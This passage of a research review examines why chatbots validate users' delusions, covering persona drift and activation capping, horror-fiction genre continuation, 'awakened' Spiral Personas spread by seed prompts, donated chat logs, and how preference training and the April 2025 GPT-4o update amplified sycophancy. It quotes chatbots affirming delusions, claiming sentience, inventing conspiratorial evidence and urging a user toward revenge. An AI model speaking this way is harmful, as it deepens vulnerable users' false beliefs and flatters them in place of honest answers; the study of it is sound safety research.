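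Three case studies show what the harmful replies looked like. In one, a user became convinced that they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but after the user kept pushing and mentioned that their family was worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". ChatGPT gave Stein-Erik Soelberg very similar reassurance.

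In another, a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with them "forever" and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In the third, Llama began claiming a special relationship with a distressed user, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In all three, the model's position on the axis had fallen. Lu and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations, so they can't show how often such replies occur.

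### Holding the model in place

To test whether the drift caused the replies, the researchers replayed the same user messages while stopping the model from moving too far from the Assistant. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations h only when their projection on the axis v falls below a floor τ:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, the floor is 10 and the projection is 6, the minimum is −4, so the formula adds 4 units along the axis and raises the projection to 10. A projection of 12 stays the same. The researchers set the floor near the Assistant's typical position and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Scores on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence, hardly changed.

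With capping, Qwen stopped encouraging the user's theory and hedged appropriately. It still comforted the isolated user but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. The user's messages were identical, so the capping must have caused the difference. This doesn't show that drift caused the original replies, because pushing a model towards a professional manner might improve many bad answers, whatever their cause. The user's messages were also replayed, so they couldn't change in response to the new replies, whereas a real user might have argued or left.

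### Two kinds of supporter

These results don't fit well with the simplest version of the imitation explanation. The supportive professional does seem to come from pretraining text, but the model gave its worst replies when it moved away from that character. On this evidence, a model that imitated therapists and consultants more consistently would validate fewer delusions.

Therapy-like conversations can move a model away from the Assistant, even though that character is associated with therapists. One possible reason is that people also confide in friends, partners and strangers, and a user who writes at night about a trauma may sound more like someone talking to a close friend than a client in a session. The model may then predict a devoted companion's reply. Such a companion is also supportive, often more effusively than the Assistant, and is probably just as much a product of pretraining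 text. On this reading, some of the harm comes from the model imitating the wrong kind of supporter.

Everyday validation probably comes from the default Assistant rather than from drift. Most of ELEPHANT's questions are single requests for advice, which leave little room for drift, yet the answers are still warm. Drift may matter more in long conversations like those in the court cases. Lu and colleagues used simulated users and three models of moderate size, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off, so their findings may not apply to ChatGPT.

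Researchers could check the distinction with Llama 3.3 70B, which Lu and colleagues studied and which often confirmed delusions in Aquilina and colleagues' study. They could measure the model's position on the axis during the conversations from the latter study. If it confirms delusions while still near the Assistant end, the default character is too credulous, and holding the model to that character would not be enough.

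## Fiction, role-play and esoteric writing as templates for delusions

Sympathetic writing might teach a model to agree with a delusion but is unlikely to teach it to add to one. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) collects press reports that ChatGPT did both with Stein-Erik Soelberg. When he asked it to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages, it claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and an ancient demonic symbol. When his mother got angry that he had switched off their shared printer, ChatGPT suggested that her reaction fitted "someone protecting a surveillance asset".

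A chatbot can affirm a delusion by agreeing with what the user already believes, or elaborate it by supplying something new, such as a piece of evidence, another conspirator or a technical name. If a man sees signals in his neighbours' headlights, a chatbot could affirm his belief by replying, "Yes, they're signalling to you." It could elaborate the belief by replying, "Two short flashes and a long one is an acknowledgement code, so they've probably given your house a designation." The second reply gives him a specific pattern to watch for and suggests that an organisation is involved.

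Therapists, advice columnists and peer supporters seldom elaborate on a person's delusions. Members of gang-stalking forums do, because they trade evidence and terminology, but those forums are probably a tiny part of the web. Thrillers and horror stories constantly build on characters' suspicions because their plots need new clues, and much occult writing looks for hidden meaning in numbers and coincidences. If chatbots elaborate on delusions because they imitate their training text, the fiction and esoteric writing in that text matter more than the supportive writing.

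Augustin and colleagues make a similar separation. They describe a chatbot that copies the user's wording, extends the user's ideas with personalised content, and fails to challenge them. They hypothesise that these three behaviours together produce an "amplification spiral", but note that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The separation helps in looking for causes, because training that makes a model agreeable could stop it from challenging users but wouldn't obviously supply the demonic symbols.

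### How a genre continues itself

A model that infers what kind of speaker will write next can also infer what kind of document it is continuing. Suppose a user writes, "Log 14. Signal inverted again at 02:10. Observer aware of me." Many of the few documents that look like this are horror stories or games. The most likely continuation is another log entry, and in a horror story the situation gets worse with the next entry.

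Readers know that a story is invented from a novel's cover or the website that hosts it. Writers rarely mention it in the text, and they deliberately avoid doing so in stories written as diaries or leaked files. A model that has learned to predict the next line of such a story can therefore continue it without marking the continuation as fiction. A chat window displays that continuation in the same format as the chatbot's factual answers, without the cues that a cover or website would provide.

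Several experiments that Augustin and colleagues review support the first step, in which the model matches the user's style. Blevins and colleagues had 16 language models complete existing dialogues and found that the models adapted to their partner's sentence length, function words and use of names. Chen and colleagues studied 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o and found that it adapted most in response to the user's first message. Gonen and colleagues showed that irrelevant details in a prompt also affect the output. For example, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". These studies used ordinary language, and nobody has tested whether closer matching makes a delusion more likely.

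A user can also start a role-play without knowing it. Shanahan and colleagues, whom Augustin and colleagues quote, write that a user may coax a chatbot into a new role "deliberately or unwittingly".

### Geoff Lewis and the SCP Foundation

In July 2025 Geoff Lewis, managing partner of the investment firm Bedrock and an investor in OpenAI, posted a video and messages about a hidden system he said he had uncovered with ChatGPT. He claimed that the system had harmed more than 7,000 people and "extinguished" 12 others, as Wilkins reports in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*. Several people in the industry worried publicly about his health. Lewis did not answer a request for comment, and he wrote in a later post that the video was "clarity", not a collapse. Social media posts can't support a diagnosis, but the screenshots he published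 are useful evidence of what ChatGPT wrote.

Readers quickly noticed that the chatbot's text resembled stories from the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write horror fiction in the form of confidential scientific reports. A typical story gives a monster a catalogue number and describes, in heavy jargon, how to contain it. ChatGPT's replies to Lewis used similar invented classifications. In one, ChatGPT wrote that "the semantic actor 'Mirrorthread'" had gone through "tiered interpretive diagnostics".

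Jeremy Howard, a Stanford digital fellow and former professor at the University of Queensland, wrote that when a model has seen a lot of text in one style, a prompt in a similar style triggers a reply in that style. The SCP site has more than 30 million words, about 30 times the length of the Harry Potter series. According to Howard, Lewis happened to use words that led ChatGPT to write in the site's style, and the replies then prompted Lewis to write more like that himself. Howard added that the stories are meant to be compelling, which could explain why they grip a reader who doesn't recognise them.

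Howard could only infer this from the style. The site would be a tiny part of any modern corpus. Its thirty million words are roughly 40 million tokens, or about seven millionths of Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. But a rare style can still dominate the prediction, as the small surveillance forum did in the earlier invented example.

The account explains the format better than it explains why ChatGPT never told Lewis that it was writing fiction. ChatGPT could evidently recognise the genre. Tangermann's *It Doesn’t Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users Into Bizarre Conspiratorial Rabbit Holes* reports that a user called David RSD asked ChatGPT about a document code from Lewis's posts. It first replied that it knew of no such archive and that the code might come from a hoax or an internet horror story. A few messages later, after he had pasted in some of Lewis's posts and one of the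 prompts from the screenshots, it was writing entries "sealed under the Model Integrity Safeguard Act", a law that doesn't appear to exist.

He then asked sceptical questions, and ChatGPT described its own output as a "fictional or symbolic framework" and not a record of anything. The model had presumably learned in pretraining both to write in this genre and to recognise it as a genre, and the conversation determined which of these the user saw. The retraction doesn't necessarily show more insight than the invented law did, because an explanation is also the most likely text to follow a sceptical question. As Tangermann points out, a person with a delusion is unlikely to ask sceptical questions.

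Futurism's journalists also got "containment logs" from ChatGPT without much trouble. David RSD's test began with Lewis's vocabulary, so it shows how the style continues once it has appeared, but not how it first appeared in Lewis's conversation.

### Spirals, flames and awakened chatbots

Lewis was one of many people who posted strange ChatGPT text in 2025. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) surveyed a group of such cases on Reddit, in which users announced that their chatbot had "awakened" and then posted long manifestos in its name. The texts repeatedly mention spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, and many use alchemical symbols. Lopez calls the characters in them "Spiral Personas". Few of the users were psychotic, in Lopez's view, but most of the personas seemed to reinforce some false belief.

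Lopez reviewed hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts by hand, avoiding AI tools for fear of tampering. Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a few until March, and a sudden increase at the start of April. Lopez could trace nearly every case to ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. The strongest apparent risk factors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Sexual or romantic role-play did not seem to be a risk factor.

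These are one reader's impressions of public posts, without a comparison group or a count of how many accounts fell into each category. They don't cover people who posted nothing, and Lopez found few transcripts of the conversations. A commenter objected that Lopez examined the texts closely but hardly considered what the users believed about them. For example, a user may post an AI's manifesto out of kindness, thinking it is a sentient being that needs help.

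If these texts have a template, New Age and occult writing is the obvious candidate, but the evidence for its share of training text is even weaker than the evidence for supportive text. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that builds on Lopez's survey, asserts that vaguely spiritual nonsense makes up "a decent share" of training data but gives no count, and no corpus audit appears to have measured it. Lu and colleagues offer indirect support, since steering their models far from the Assistant often produced mystical, theatrical prose, but the models could have learned that style from fantasy novels, religious texts or poetry.

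### What real conversations contain

Donated chat logs give a fuller view than screenshots do. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o in 81% of chats. They defined 28 behaviours, had a Gemini model mark which ones each message showed, and checked 560 of its decisions by hand. Gemini's agreement with the human majority was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters.

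Nine of the 19 logs included new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of AI sentience. Six contained rituals, and four contained beliefs about supernatural powers. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21% of its messages and gave the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5%, often by restating what the user had said and then extending it. One chatbot told a user, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." Such lines are much more common in science fiction about machines that become conscious than on support forums.

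In the most disturbing example of elaboration, a user threatened to kill people at an AI company, which he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him as "retribution incarnate". This goes far beyond agreement, because it turns his anger into a story.

Another participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. This is the clearest case of the proposed mechanism, since the user knew at first that the text was invented. But many people write stories with chatbots without developing such beliefs, and the study has no comparison group. This is also only one of 19 cases, all from people who had come to harm.

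Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same logs to ask who keeps a delusion going. A Gemini-style annotation of each message isn't needed to follow the idea. Every message either endorses a delusion or doesn't, and each endorsement makes later ones more likely by an amount that fades:

log-odds that a message endorses a delusion = speaker's baseline + remaining influence of earlier endorsements

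The researchers estimated this influence separately for the user and the chatbot. Strength and average influence are measured in log-odds, and a turn is one message from whichever of them is being influenced.

| Whose endorsement | Whose later messages | Strength | Turns until it halves | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's | Chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot's | User's | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
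| User's | User's | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's | Chatbot's | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a large effect on the chatbot, but the effect soon fades. Three turns after its peak, it adds only about 0.06 to the log-odds, while the chatbot's own endorsement still adds about 0.56. This fits a model that continues its own text, and it would let a story persist long after the user prompted it. Mehta and colleagues also report that some conversations seem to have begun as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into belief.

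The fit became much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, which counts against the idea that chatbots only echo users. But the analysis is observational, and two parties who stay on one subject for an hour will produce runs of similar messages even if neither influences the other. The annotating model was also given the three messages before each one it labelled, so an endorsement may have affected how it labelled the next few. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3%, but a long reply has more room for an endorsement than a short question.

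### Simulated users and published cases

A simulation can include the comparison group that the logs lack. The researchers behind *AI Psychosis* chose 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in communities such as r/Paranoia and r/Depersonalization. They matched them by language and posting habits with 18,596 users who kept away from mental-health forums. A small model, GPT-5-nano, imitated a user from five of their posts and talked for 34 turns with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. The score rose by 0.018 to 0.021 per turn for the first group and fell by 0.012 to 0.014 for the second. (A steady rise of 0.021 would take a score that averages 0.75 past its maximum, so the increase must have levelled off.)

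The score rose fastest in conversations about whether reality is fake, and also rose in those about astrology and about stories and characters. The result for stories is weak evidence that fiction contributes to delusion. The classifier learned partly from posts in r/MaladaptiveDreaming, where people describe absorbing daydreams, so it could easily score an innocent conversation about an imaginary character as delusion-related.

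The models' wording complicates the case for fiction as the template. In conversations about the world being unreal, they wrote that "some philosophers have proposed simulation theories", and elsewhere they used phrases such as "one possible interpretation is". This reads like an encyclopedia or a popular science article. A chatbot can elaborate a delusion by explaining it, without any plot, and explanatory prose is far more common on the web than horror stories.

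When the researchers told the model the classifier's score for the user's latest message, the trend reversed. For GPT-5, it went from a rise of 0.021 per turn to a fall of 0.019. The simulated user is also a language model that tends to continue whatever text it is given, so some of the rise could come from two models extending each other's text.

In *Delusions by design*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 15 published cases and found three recurring themes: spiritual or messianic revelation, a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Often the person had first used the chatbot for practical tasks. The team's longer account in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, which Augustin and colleagues summarise, covers 20 cases from the media. It describes people and chatbots as creating delusions together, gradually drifting away from shared reality until the person's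 behaviour changes.

Journalists tend to choose striking cases, and their reports rarely include a psychiatric assessment. Some of the people in Moore and colleagues' logs had also appeared in the press, so the logs and the press reports may cover some of the same cases. Morrin and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far suggests that chatbots reinforce delusions, not that they cause schizophrenia in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

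### Why the same themes, and why spring 2025

If chatbots only continued the user's genre, their output should vary from user to user. A user who writes like a physicist should get something like a physics paper, and one who writes like a prophet should get scripture. The subjects in the logs do vary in this way, but Lopez found that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same spirals. The shared theme of AI sentience is easy to explain, since anyone who talks to a machine for months may wonder whether it is conscious. Alchemical triangles and titles like "Flamebearer" are too specific to explain this way.

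The timing is a second difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the burst came about eleven months later. Unless OpenAI retrained the model on new text in between, its pretraining had not changed. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March 2025, which would make post-training the main cause. The better-known sycophantic update came in late April, too late to have started the burst. But Lopez's dates depend partly on users' later accounts of when their chatbots "awakened", and these could easily be wrong by a few weeks.

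The concentration in GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it looks. Lopez cites an estimate that GPT-4o served 65% of ChatGPT queries at the time. If so, its 81% share of the identified chats in Moore and colleagues' logs is only somewhat higher than expected by chance. Stronger evidence is that other models rarely started these conversations, although many would continue one. Lopez also points to a "spiritual bliss" state in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 and suspects that it is the same phenomenon. If that is right, a cause specific to OpenAI's post-training can't fully explain it, and text that both companies used becomes a more plausible cause.

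ChatGPT's memory is another possible explanation. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, which in effect turns many short conversations into one long one. Users credited the feature. Memory would help a persona persist from one day to the next, but it can't explain why strangers got similar personas, and the burst seems to have begun before the launch. Some users also preserved personas without the feature. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations.

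Circulating prompts could be the best explanation for the shared vocabulary. Users post "seeds", short texts meant to awaken someone else's chatbot. Lopez found that about half of the few seeds tried worked even on GPT-5. A search of Reddit would find the people who share seeds. Lopez nevertheless thinks most of the themes arose independently, citing users who were upset to see their private insights in other people's posts and assumed theft. This is only mild evidence, since people often forget where they picked up a phrase.

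*Persona Parasitology* develops the circulation account by treating the text pattern as the thing that spreads and the persona as a symptom. It predicts that within about a year distinct variants should appear, suited to different routes such as Reddit posts or private relationships. Decorative features like spirals should change over time, while features that help the pattern spread, such as pleas for continuity, should last. The essay says that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against the account. Nobody appears to have published a test of these predictions.

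An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the belief the same and changing the style. A researcher could write the headlights story as a plain complaint, a laboratory log, an astrology column and a piece of scripture, then send each to several dated versions of GPT-4o from new accounts with memory off. Only OpenAI is sure to have all the versions. If the model is continuing the genre, each reply should follow the style of its message in every version. If post-training is the cause, the replies should converge on spirals whatever the style, but only in versions after the responsible update. Repeating the test with memory on, over many sessions, would show what memory adds.

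The seed explanation can be tested differently, using the existing logs. Moore and colleagues could find the first mention of spirals or awakening in each log and check whether the user had pasted in a prompt beforehand. If the chatbot usually introduced the theme without such a prompt, the circulation of these prompts can't be the main cause.

Researchers could test the role of pretraining text directly by training two small open models, one with horror sites and esoteric writing in its corpus and one without. If the two models invented codes and secret organisations equally often, the source would have to be something much harder to filter out, such as ordinary novels or the explanatory writing found throughout the web.

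## Preference training and user feedback

A model pretrained on forums, novels and self-help books can respond to a distressed person in many styles. Preference training changes how often the model uses each style, so it could turn an occasional comforting style into the usual one without teaching the model any new way to comfort people.

### How an occasional style becomes the usual one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this should happen. They assume a developer who wants the model to earn a high reward but also to stay close to the model that training started from. If training finds the best compromise, each reply's probability becomes

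new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is the reward model's score for the reply, and β is larger when the developer lets training move further from the starting model.

Suppose a man writes that his wife has left him and he can't see the point of anything. The starting model comforts him in 30% of its replies, and β × reward is 2 higher for those replies than for the rest. Training multiplies their weight by e², or about 7.39, so their share becomes

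0.30 × 7.39 / (0.30 × 7.39 + 0.70) ≈ 76%

The chatbots in the first ELEPHANT study validated users 76% of the time, compared with 22% for human answers. To raise the rate from 22% to 76%, the advantage would have to be about 2.4.

A modest preference for comforting replies among raters is enough to produce an advantage of this size. In a standard reward model, the difference between two replies' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater picks the first over the second. If raters pick the comforting reply in 65% of comparisons, the difference is 0.62. That difference raises the share of comforting replies from 30% to 44% when β is 1, and to 76% when β is 3.2.

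The effect also depends on how common the style was to begin with.

| Starting rate | After an advantage of 1 | After an advantage of 2 | After an advantage of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 51% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

If the starting model never writes a certain kind of reply, preference training can't make that reply more common, however high its reward. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification also nearly vanishes when a model is so sure of its answer that its replies hardly vary. The preference explanation therefore depends partly on the imitation explanation, because an earlier stage has to supply the supportive replies, and a model first learns to write them in pretraining.

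However, the immediate source of the validation may be fine-tuning. Most recipes begin preference training from the fine-tuned checkpoint, which already validated most users in the three open families that Yang and colleagues followed. Between that checkpoint and the released model, validation rates changed as if comforting replies had an advantage of about 0.4 in OLMo 3, −0.3 in SmolLM3 and −0.2 in Tülu 3, all well below 2.

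The formula also covers replies whose rewards vary. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for any one prompt, agreement rises exactly when agreeing with the user and exp(β × reward) are positively correlated across the starting model's replies. When β is small, this depends on whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward. When β is large, a few replies with very high rewards can outweigh the average.

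Suppose that half of a model's replies agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction earns a reward of 1, while one in ten agreeing replies earns 4 and the rest earn 0. Corrections earn more on average (1 versus 0.4), and when training favors high-reward replies only weakly (β = 0.1), the share of agreeing replies falls slightly, to 49%. When it favors them more strongly (β = 1), the share rises to 70%. An especially moving kind of agreement could therefore spread even though raters usually prefer corrections.

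### Whether people reward support

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that the raters they studied favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, even when the answers were similar in truthfulness and quality. This finding is about the raters, not the assistants of that year, which are long out of date.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models have learned this preference. They used factual questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but endorsements scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

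They next drew several replies to each question from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common where the reward favoured endorsement and rarer where it favoured correction. Overall, a version of the model trained by RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the fine-tuned version.

Unlike those questions, a request for comfort has no right answer. While building ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues collected 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public datasets (PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSYS-Chat-1M) and compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. The comparison is a simple test of averages, so length could explain part of the difference, since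 longer answers have more room for comforting sentences.

If these data are typical, training on people's choices would make a chatbot warmer without making it more credulous. Preference training had roughly this effect on OLMo 3, raising emotional validation and reducing framing acceptance on the r/AmITheAsshole posts. For a deluded user, the preference for warmth would matter mainly if warmth also made the chatbot more likely to agree.

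People reward being told that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined themselves as the poster, whom the community had blamed. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or sided with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be sycophantic with some participants and not with others.

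In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. Their trust in it was 6% to 9% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were less willing to repair the relationship. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

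Each participant saw only one kind of reply and rated it, much as a ChatGPT user does with the thumbs-up button. The results are therefore more relevant to user feedback than to paid raters' comparisons of two answers. They also concern endorsement more than comfort. In the first experiment, the researchers varied the tone as well by adding phrases like "I'm here for you" to some replies. The friendlier tone didn't change how participants judged the conflict, though it had small effects on their trust and their wish to return. In the version that *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 participants and also find that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

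These were everyday quarrels, chosen to avoid distressing anyone, and participants only stated an intention to return. Augustin and colleagues note that in logs Moore and colleagues collected from people who had come to harm, conversations were more likely to continue when the chatbot endorsed a delusion, gave the user's ideas grand significance or misrepresented its own abilities. A person absorbed in a delusion may keep writing whatever the chatbot replies, so the correlation doesn't show that the endorsement kept them there. But a developer who took long conversations as a sign of quality would reward these replies either way.

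### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

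In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback when trying to improve the model's default personality, and that this had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its second explanation, OpenAI says it starts from a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

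Small changes in weighting can have large effects in the formula of Shapira and colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreeable reply scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. With only the primary signal and β at 1, a 30% starting rate of agreeable replies falls to 14%. If the primary signal is instead weighted 0.6 and the thumbs signal 0.4, the agreeable reply scores 0.2 points higher overall and the rate rises from 30% to 34%, even though the scores on each signal are the same.

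Besides the thumbs signal, the update included changes to memory and "fresher data", and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. The company has not published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so it is unclear whether the thumbs signal alone caused the episode.

The two explanations also seem inconsistent, since the first describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models, while the second presents a reward signal based on it as new. OpenAI may have used the feedback in some other way before. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who took the second explanation to mean that this was the first such reward. Lowe considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

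Before launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between paired replies and their usage patterns. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. Users' approval therefore served as a reward during training and also influenced the decision to release.

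The withdrawn version was live for only a few days, so it can't account for Stein-Erik Soelberg's months of conversation, which continued until August. If post-training on user feedback contributed to his case, it did so through versions that OpenAI considered acceptable. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It also says that deeply personal advice wasn't a primary focus at the time, because fewer people had used ChatGPT for this a year earlier.

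### When warmth brings agreement

Raters who choose comforting replies could unintentionally train a chatbot to agree with false beliefs if comfort and agreement are linked inside the model. The warmth experiment described earlier, in which researchers fine-tuned five chatbots on friendlier versions of ordinary answers, suggests that they are linked. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives more detail on the chatbots' errors.

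Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. It was largest, at 11.9 points, when the user's message also expressed sadness, which is when users are most likely to want comfort. It fell to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

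The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. They refused harmful requests at about the same rate as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and school maths, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only these tests before release would probably have missed the problem, as OpenAI did with its April update.

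The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what preference training does. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why the warmer models also agreed more. Human conversations may contain many situations where kindness and honesty conflict, and a model trained on that text learns to give up one for the other. Or raters in earlier preference training may have taught the models to put harmony first.

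The first reason belongs to the imitation explanation and the second to the preference explanation. The results fit both explanations because the five chatbots were already post-trained. Giving the same warm answers to a base model whose corpus predates ChatGPT would help distinguish the two. If that model also made more mistakes with sad users, human text would be enough to explain the link.

### Agreement without flattery in the data

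In Yang and colleagues' tests, preference training reduced how often models abandoned correct answers, from 53% to 48% for SmolLM3 and from 51% to 45% for Tülu 3. But in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the same kind of training made OLMo 3 far more likely to give in on multiple-choice questions. In that study's experiments, the choice of models that wrote the training answers explained much of the difference.

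About half of OLMo 3's preference data treats Qwen3-32B's answers as better than those of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. With one writer on each side, the reward that best explains the labels is

reward(answer) = log(probability that the preferred writer gives it / probability that the rejected writer gives it)

When Qwen3-32B writes the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B writes the rejected ones, preference training moves the model towards whatever distinguishes Qwen3-32B's responses, whether or not anyone values the difference. One difference is that Qwen3-32B gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

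When the researchers trained OLMo 3's fine-tuned checkpoint on these pairs alone, the share of correct answers it abandoned rose from 12% to 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then tried 15 pairs of writers from three model families. The log ratio of the two writers' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones increased capitulation at least as much as DPO did.

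They also checked whether a general reward for agreement, as Shapira and colleagues describe, could explain the result. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 judged that 5.9% of the preferred answers in the data and 6.4% of the rejected ones endorsed the user's stance. When only one of the two answers endorsed a premise, that answer was preferred 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% if it was false. The preferences in these data favored accuracy, yet the model trained on them gave in more easily.

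This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the reward in the situation where the behaviour appears. Only 4% of OLMo 3's preference examples have more than one exchange, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 examples. The model therefore has to extrapolate from the two writers' general habits to work out how it should respond to an objection.

Such a signal is hard to remove. Deleting the 60,000 pairs that a detection method flagged as most responsible did not lower capitulation. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to reproduce the full effect, so it does not seem to come from a small set of bad examples.

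A GPT judge picked Tülu 3's preference pairs from answers by many different models, and the official preference stage slightly lowered capitulation. When the researchers repeated the training with answers from the two Qwen models instead, capitulation more than doubled from its fine-tuned level. The same algorithm can thus raise or lower capitulation, depending on which models wrote the answers.

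These results cover only factual multiple-choice questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody has tested whether a tendency to comfort people spreads in the same way, but the formula gives a reason to expect it. If the preferred writer comforts people more often than the rejected one, training should pass that tendency on to the trained model, even when comfort played no part in choosing the writers. The immediate cause would then be another company's post-training rather than raters' tastes or forum text.

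### Open recipes and commercial chatbots

Most of what researchers know about preference training comes from recipes like those of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which used no ratings from users. Products like ChatGPT are also trained on feedback from their users.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. They haven't tested this, but delusions would be an extreme case. If a man wrote that his neighbours were signalling with their headlights, an independent rater would probably mark down a reply that agreed, but the man himself might well give it a thumbs-up.

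Commercial developers also repeat the process. Existing models write some of the ideal responses that OpenAI uses for fine-tuning, so one version's habits can pass into the starting point of the next. If each of five updates raised the log-odds of a comforting reply by 0.4, and each new version started from the rate at which the last one ended, a rate of 30% would rise to 76%, although the change from any single update would look modest. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show whether anything like this happened.

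Open recipes may also contain a hidden earlier effect of this kind, because frontier chatbots wrote many of the answers used for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that preference training plays a secondary role is well supported for the three recipes they studied, but it doesn't establish where the frontier chatbots got their conversational style.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt and keep using their products. Yet commercial training can also reduce sycophancy. OpenAI's primary reward signal restrained it until the April update weakened that signal, and in tests by Aquilina and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed far fewer delusions than the open models did. A company that collects feedback from millions of users has a stronger source of bias than the open recipes do, but it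 also has the resources to use more signals to counter that bias.

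## Training that reduces validation of delusions and despair

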